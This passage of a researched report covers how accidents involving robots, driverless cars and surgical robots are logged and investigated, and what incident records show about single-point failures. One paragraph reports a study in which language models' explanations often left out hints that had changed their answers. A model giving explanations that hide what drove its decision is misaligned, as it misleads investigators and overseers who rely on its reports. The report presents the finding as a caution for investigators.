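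IEEE Spectrum says that a vehicle's event data recorder provides information on what happened and its data storage system on why, but this overstates what the data storage system records. Its list of mode changes establishes whether the driver or the software had control at a given moment, but does not explain why the software failed to detect a pedestrian.

The UN's new Regulation 185 on automated driving systems will add more detail. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

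China's standard requires more than a list of mode changes. The final text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) requires a record whenever the automated system requests braking harder than 5 m/s². The following details come from the consultation draft, and some may have changed in the final version. The recorder saves data from 15 seconds before the event to up to five seconds after it. It logs the position and speed of up to nine objects ten times a second, the system's commands four times a second and the driver's readiness to take over twice a second. For each object, it records only the most probable type. In a case like the Tempe crash, investigators would see the classification change from vehicle to bicycle, but not whether the system had rated "pedestrian" almost as probable.

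The draft also has sensible rules for when the recorder's memory is full. Near-miss data may not overwrite crash data, and the recorder may erase locked crash data only after the manufacturer has stored a safe copy.

The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those on logging. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to exempt machinery from direct application of the Act and to let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead.

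The warehouse robot's logging duties would therefore come mainly from the Machinery Regulation. The regulation's one-year rule applies only to the decisions of software that performs a safety function. Read literally, it could cover the safety controller's decision to brake but not the steering model's decision to drive towards a person. A model that no longer learns after leaving the factory may not count as self-evolving. The site should record both the braking and steering decisions anyway, since an investigator would need to compare them.

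### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to continuously record sensor data and the machine's internal state, including its decisions. They called it ethical because nobody can hold a designer or operator accountable for an accident without finding out how and why it happened.

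A draft open standard for social robots, such as care robots and robot toys, was published in 2022. It describes a device or software module that securely records what the robot senses, what it decides and how it moves. Unlike a car's event data recorder, the module is also meant to cover near misses and harm that involves no impact, such as when a care robot fails to call for help after someone falls.

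Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues also proposed testing the idea with staged accidents. Volunteers play the injured person and the witnesses, and investigators try to reconstruct the event from interviews and the robot's data. The organisers know what really happened, so they can easily spot missing data. The exercise is a weaker test of whether a company would hand over embarrassing data after a real accident.

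The researchers recognised a limit to the comparison with aviation. Flight recorders are useful because independent investigators have a legal right to the data and the skill to interpret it. In most countries, a person hurt by a care robot has no such investigators to turn to. The researchers therefore proposed both a recorder and a process for investigating accidents.

### What inputs and outputs leave unexplained

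If the log shows a clear image of a crouching worker, followed by the model's command to drive on, investigators can tell that the camera worked and the model erred, but not why it erred. The cause may have been the worker's dark overalls, the shrink wrap behind the worker, or a lack of crouching people in the training data.

Investigators who have the exact model and inputs can run the model again with the overalls lightened in the image and check whether the command changes. They need the uncompressed images, and the software settings and random numbers the model used. Even then, small rounding differences between processors can change a borderline result. If lighter overalls make the robot stop, the site can use that finding when it sets its clothing rules, but investigators still won't know which other images would cause the same error.

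A log can also include a language model's explanation of its decision, but the explanation is another output and may omit what influenced the decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but an investigator should still treat a logged explanation as a lead to check against the sensor data.

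The same caution applies to people. The log shows that worker 17 approved the lift, but not whether the worker looked at the aisle or at the screen.

### Who may see the data

Companies that run automated cars in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA. Tesla asked the regulator to redact parts of its reports to protect confidential business information, according to Engadget. The redactions kept the cause of its two remote-driving crashes in Austin hidden until May 2026. A detailed description could show competitors where the software struggles, but that risk doesn't seem to justify withholding whether a person or the software was driving. NHTSA could publish that in every case and let companies withhold the technical details.

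Injured people can have trouble getting data about their own crash. In a Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2019, Tesla said it could not find key data from the car. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla's lawyers said the company had not known it had the data. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

In China, the argument has centred on driver assistance that switches off about a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher, told National Business Daily that the party with more information should bear more of the burden of proof. Ji said the data could also help a manufacturer show that the driver had failed to take over.

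On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that partly adopts this approach. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that courts may require manufacturers, sellers and operators to provide true and complete event records, but only "within the necessary scope". According to the law firm Hunton's *China's Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes*, a party that withholds relevant evidence risks an adverse inference, meaning the court may assume the evidence would have harmed that party's case. Hunton also notes that courts must consider whether data was authentic before it entered a blockchain, which, like a hash chain, cannot verify this.

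*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports on a draft traffic law that would hold a manufacturer responsible for a traffic violation unless it proved that the violation was unrelated to the automated driving function. The law would also let the police obtain vehicle data after a crash.

These powers help only if the data exists. GB 44497 covers Level 3 and above, but the disputes over last-second disengagement mostly concern Level 2 cars. Even at Level 3, under the consultation draft, the recorder works only while the automated system is active. If the system switches off a second before the impact without having requested hard braking, the recorder may hold only the time of the switch, to the nearest second. The event data recorder would still capture the impact, but not what the automated system had detected.

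The EU is taking a step similar to China's. For products sold from 9 December 2026, its new product liability directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The logs kept under the Machinery Regulation are less accessible because they exist only to show authorities that the machine meets the rules.

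More detailed records also capture more bystanders. UN Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and information about the driver, according to the text on EUR-Lex. This protects privacy, but investigators then need other evidence to link a recording to a particular crash. China's draft standard includes the time and a location accurate to about 11 metres, and both it and the UN's new regulation call for images of the surroundings. Others will want these images too. Police in Los Angeles, for example, have used video from a Waymo car to investigate a hit-and-run.

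In a warehouse, the images mostly show employees. If supervisors used the log to count how often each worker stopped a robot, workers might hesitate before pressing the button. The site can log worker numbers instead of names, let only the safety officer see the list that matches them, and bar managers from using the data to rate performance. It can also delete ordinary video after a week without breaking the hash chain, because the chain needs only the video's hash. A worker who wants images of a near miss then has seven days to ask for them, unless somebody pressed the mark button.

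## What incident records show about single-point failures

Most logs stay with the company that owns the machine, so the public learns about failures mainly from accident files, crash reports and the news. These records rarely show whether one part, link or person was the only control. Researchers have to infer this from descriptions a few sentences long, or rely on the few accidents that investigators have examined thoroughly.

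### Workplace accident files

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. By comparison, Manufacturing Dive reports 5,070 fatal work injuries of all kinds in the US in 2024. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases, and in 32 of the 41 it touched the victim while moving under its own power.

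The main source on serious injuries is the reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

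According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same files, these reports cover only 32 of 54 states and territories because the others run their own safety programmes. The excluded states include Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most robot-related deaths in Layne's count, with six each.

Insurance claims include milder injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, which cost $8.3 million in total. Six people with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of that sum. Many of the "robot-related" injuries did not involve a robot hitting somebody. Contact with objects and equipment led to 58% of the claims, but 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips.

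The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Layne's count of deaths has the same limitation. It stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot may well have fallen, but nobody can calculate by how much.

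The descriptions also omit details that matter for override. In 55% of the Ohio claims, the researchers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether its power was on. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, but this count can't be reliably compared with the US figures because the reporting rules differ.

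None of these files includes the injuries that robots prevent by doing dangerous work. ITIF (2025), a US think tank, summarises a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries, in which a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 2% fewer injuries. A site that replaced its robots with people pushing heavy trolleys might eliminate robot accidents and still have more injuries overall.

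### People inside the fence

The first known robot death in the United States fits a pattern that recurs in later incident records. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The arm of a robot that also fetched parts hit him on the head. Layne, who does not name Williams, reports that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for 30 minutes. In 1983 a jury ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

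Kenji Urada died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a robot that had malfunctioned. Opening the gate in the safety fence would have cut the power, but according to press reports at the time, he climbed over the fence and accidentally switched the robot on. Its arm pushed him against another machine. His colleagues reportedly did not know how to stop it.

The interlock on the gate would have protected Urada only if he had used the gate. A second switch on the same gate would not have saved him. He needed a safeguard that acted on the robot itself, such as a lockable power switch whose key he could keep in his pocket.

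Of the 41 deaths Layne found, 24 have descriptions that mention maintenance. Seventeen of those descriptions specify the work, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The share that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Longer descriptions probably account for at least part of the rise, since the census made more room for text in 2011.

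Layne also describes deaths that government investigators examined in detail. One person accidentally triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck them. Another was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. In all these cases the robot still had power. The worker's only protection was their own decision to switch it off and lock it, which makes the worker a single point of failure.

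The forklift case resembles the unexpected restart in the warehouse robot's risk map. The main control for that hazard is a lockable power switch. The site has to make the switch quick to use, because a worker who clears ten jams a day will be tempted to skip it.

OSHA fined GE Appliances $193,585 after finding that the company let workers bypass the safety doors of its machines, Manufacturing Dive reports. In the Ohio data, a claim for permanent total disability cost about $678,000 on average. A fine of this size therefore gives employers less financial reason to keep the doors in use than the cost of such an injury does.

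### Crashes, operations and the AI Incident Database

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 assistance was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The records therefore include crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. In its first summary, published in June 2022, NHTSA counted 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 of cars with Level 2 assistance over about ten months.

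The higher number doesn't show that Level 2 is more dangerous, because far more cars have it and companies whose cars transmit data automatically learn about more crashes than companies that wait for customers to complain. NHTSA also narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025, so a later fall in the count may not mean fewer crashes. The reports don't establish what caused a crash. Companies can also ask to keep parts of them confidential, which is how Tesla's remote-driving crashes stayed hidden for months.

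Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can at least calculate a crash rate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company claims, based on 170 million driverless miles, that it is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This is Waymo's own comparison, but a crash count without the mileage would be much less informative.

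The largest source of incident records on surgical robots is a US Food and Drug Administration database of reports on medical devices. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. The most common malfunctions were burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient (about 15% of the reports), followed by electrical sparks and unintended instrument movements.

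The researchers estimated that the rate of injuries and deaths had been fairly stable since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. The estimate is uncertain because hospitals report some events late or not at all, and a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. The analysis also predates most surgical robots now in use.

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors have compiled since 2020, covers harms from all kinds of AI, mostly based on press reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could come from more harm, more AI in use, or more journalists looking for such stories.

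The database is useful for finding cases but not for counting them. It counts the Uber crash that killed one person in Tempe as a single incident, and does the same for the entire collection of more than 10,000 surgical reports analysed by Alemzadeh and colleagues.

Official statements can leave out harm too. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a news agency report, mentions no recorded accidents or injuries in the Wuhan outage, although earlier press reports described vehicles hitting the stopped taxis from behind. A minor collision that the drivers settle between themselves may never appear in police records.

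### What the failures cost

The table collects cases from the earlier sections. The second column names the control that, judged in hindsight, had no effective backup.

| Case | Control without a backup | Machines | Deaths and injuries | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Software that matched the beam to the treatment | 4 of the 11 installed | 6 overdoses, 3 fatal | Out of routine use from February 1987 until repaired; lawsuits settled |
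| Phobos 1, 1988 | Check of the command sequence | 1 probe | None | Loss of the probe |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The system's classification of the aircraft | 1 battery | 2 deaths | Loss of the aircraft |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | The operator's attention | 1 car | 1 death | About nine months without tests on public roads; private settlement |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | One sensor for each MCAS activation | 2 crashed; 387 grounded | 346 deaths | 20-month US grounding; $2.5 billion criminal settlement |
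| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Software that classified the collision | 1 car; 950 recalled | 1 serious injury | Suspended permits, about $2.1 million in fines, closure of the service |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Remote staff answering requests | Number not published | None reported | Service paused |
| School bus, Austin, 2026 | One remote agent's answer | 1 car | None | Federal investigation |
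| Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | Probably the cloud connection | About 100 cars | None in official reports | Four months without service in the city; national permit freeze |

The most visible penalties are often a small part of the cost. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. Its later settlement included a criminal penalty of $244 million, and most of the rest of the settlement went to airlines and the families of the dead.

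Cruise's fines were $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. All three were for withholding or misreporting details of the crash, mainly that the car had dragged the woman, and not for the collision itself. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The crash was one reason, but the company also cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

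An outage at one company, Baidu, led China to suspend new autonomous driving permits across the industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that from April companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. The suspension also affected Pony AI and WeRide, whose existing services were running normally. Baidu's shares fell by 3.9%, according to Semafor.

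The safety review ended in late June, and by 23 July authorities were gradually issuing robotaxi permits again in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Competitors had lost about three months of expansion, and because the cause was still undisclosed, they had not learned which fault to look for in their own cars.

### A fault in one machine and a fault in a fleet

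A software fault can endanger people around every robot that runs the same version, while a worn brake endangers only the people around one robot. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per day of breaking down and needing a recovery crew. If the breakdowns are independent, the fleet has one a day on average, and more than five on the same day only about once every four and a half years. If one shared fault causes them all, all 1,000 cars stop together once every 1,000 days on average.

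Two fleets can have the same average number of breakdowns, but six recovery crews would almost always be enough for the fleet with independent faults and nearly useless for the fleet with a shared fault. Ordinary accident statistics count breakdowns per mile, so they do not distinguish between the two fleets.

Sharing software also has an advantage, because a fleet finds rare faults quickly. At half a million trips a week, the Waymo fleet would encounter a fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips about five times a week. A single car, making roughly 130 trips a week, would take about 15 years to encounter it once. The company can then fix the fault in every car within days, without bringing any to a workshop.

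Waymo had issued eight recalls by the end of November 2026. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) cites the movement of towed vehicles and the detection of poles as reasons for earlier recalls. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, the company recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar objects, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that an improved version had replaced the recalled software in every car by 26 December 2024, four months before the company decided on the recall.

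The date of a recall is a poor guide to when a fault existed, as is the number of cars recalled to how often the fault caused trouble. That number includes every car with the software, not just the ones that malfunctioned.

The freeway recalls show that one fault in shared software can affect every car that runs it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). The company started installing a correction on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026).

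The correction did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, again without collisions. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 cars, and the company is still developing a remedy.

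The same happened with school buses. Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. A fleet-wide update can remove a fault from thousands of cars in two weeks, but only if the engineers have understood the fault.

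The company can narrow the operating domain until a correction is ready. After a car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to avoid fast roads that might flood, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026). This rules out some journeys, but it doesn't depend on the software recognising deep water.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents over 40 days. At half a million trips a week, they made nearly 2.9 million trips in that time, or about 260,000 per incident. Most trips never pass a closed freeway lane, so incidents per closed lane encountered would be a more useful measure, but Waymo has not published that figure. If the cars encountered only 1,100 such lanes, they entered one in every hundred, which would give road workers good reason to worry.

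### Would redundancy have prevented the harm?

The best evidence comes from the Therac-25, because the same software fault only blew fuses in the Therac-20, which had independent hardware circuits. The machines also differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but few accident records offer one as close.

The evidence on the 737 MAX is nearly as good. On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors disagreed by far more than the redesigned system allows, so comparing them would have kept MCAS off. The crew would still have had to deal with the faulty readings on their instruments.

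Volvo's simulations of the Uber crash suggest that the car's own emergency braking would probably have helped, but they may overstate the benefit because they assumed ideal sensors.

The case for redundancy is weaker in the Cruise incident, because a second pedestrian detector might not have prevented the dragging. A rule that kept the car stationary after any collision would probably have prevented it, but that is an inference from the sequence of events, and nobody has published a test of it.

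The cause of the Wuhan incident is not public, so it is unclear whether a second connection would have helped. If the cloud platform itself failed, a second mobile connection to it would have made no difference.

In two other cases, the wrong answer in Austin and the queue in San Francisco, the problem came from asking a person to check, which counts against the rule that more checks are safer. A second check that could only keep a car stationary might have prevented the Austin violation, but it would have worsened the San Francisco jam.

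The industrial deaths need yet another remedy. Two scanners outside a robot's fence do not protect anyone already inside it, so the most common pattern in Layne's data supports locking off the power rather than duplicating sensors.

### How famous cases distort the picture

The cases in the table are famous because they went wrong and somebody investigated them. When a second channel works, there is usually no accident to report. Hardly anyone would have heard of the blown fuses in the Therac-20 if the Therac-25 had not injured people.

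A list of accidents that leaves out uneventful cases can make redundancy look more effective than it is. If 80% of machines depended on a single channel and adding a second made no difference, about 80% of accidents would still involve single-channel machines. In a sample of ten accidents, there would be a 38% chance that nine or more involved such machines.

To estimate how a single channel affects the risk of an accident, researchers also need data on machines that had no accident. Suppose nine in ten machines in accidents had a single channel, compared with four in five of all machines. The ratio of single-channel machines to others would be 9 to 1 in accidents and 4 to 1 overall, so the risk with a single channel would be 9/4, or 2.25, times as high. No public database contains the overall ratio for robots or driverless cars.

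Hindsight can also make an accident look like a single-point failure, because after almost any accident an investigator can name one more barrier that would have stopped it. The Uber crash could appear in the table under the operator's attention, the software's changing classifications, the disabled Volvo brakes or the missing second operator, so it involved several failures.

The selection can also hide the value of redundancy. Companies tend to add redundant channels to their most dangerous machines, so these machines may have more serious accidents than simpler ones even if the extra channels prevent some. A fair comparison has to match machines that do similar work among a similar number of people.

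The warehouse site could collect more useful evidence than the public files contain. Each time the steering model keeps driving towards a person and the scanner stops the robot, the log records a direct test of the second channel after the first has failed. If the scanner worked in all of 50 such events, its chance of failing in the next one would be below about 6% (3/50), with 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 events without a failure. A single site should not have that many near misses, but sites with the same robot could pool theirs, along with their robots' operating hours.
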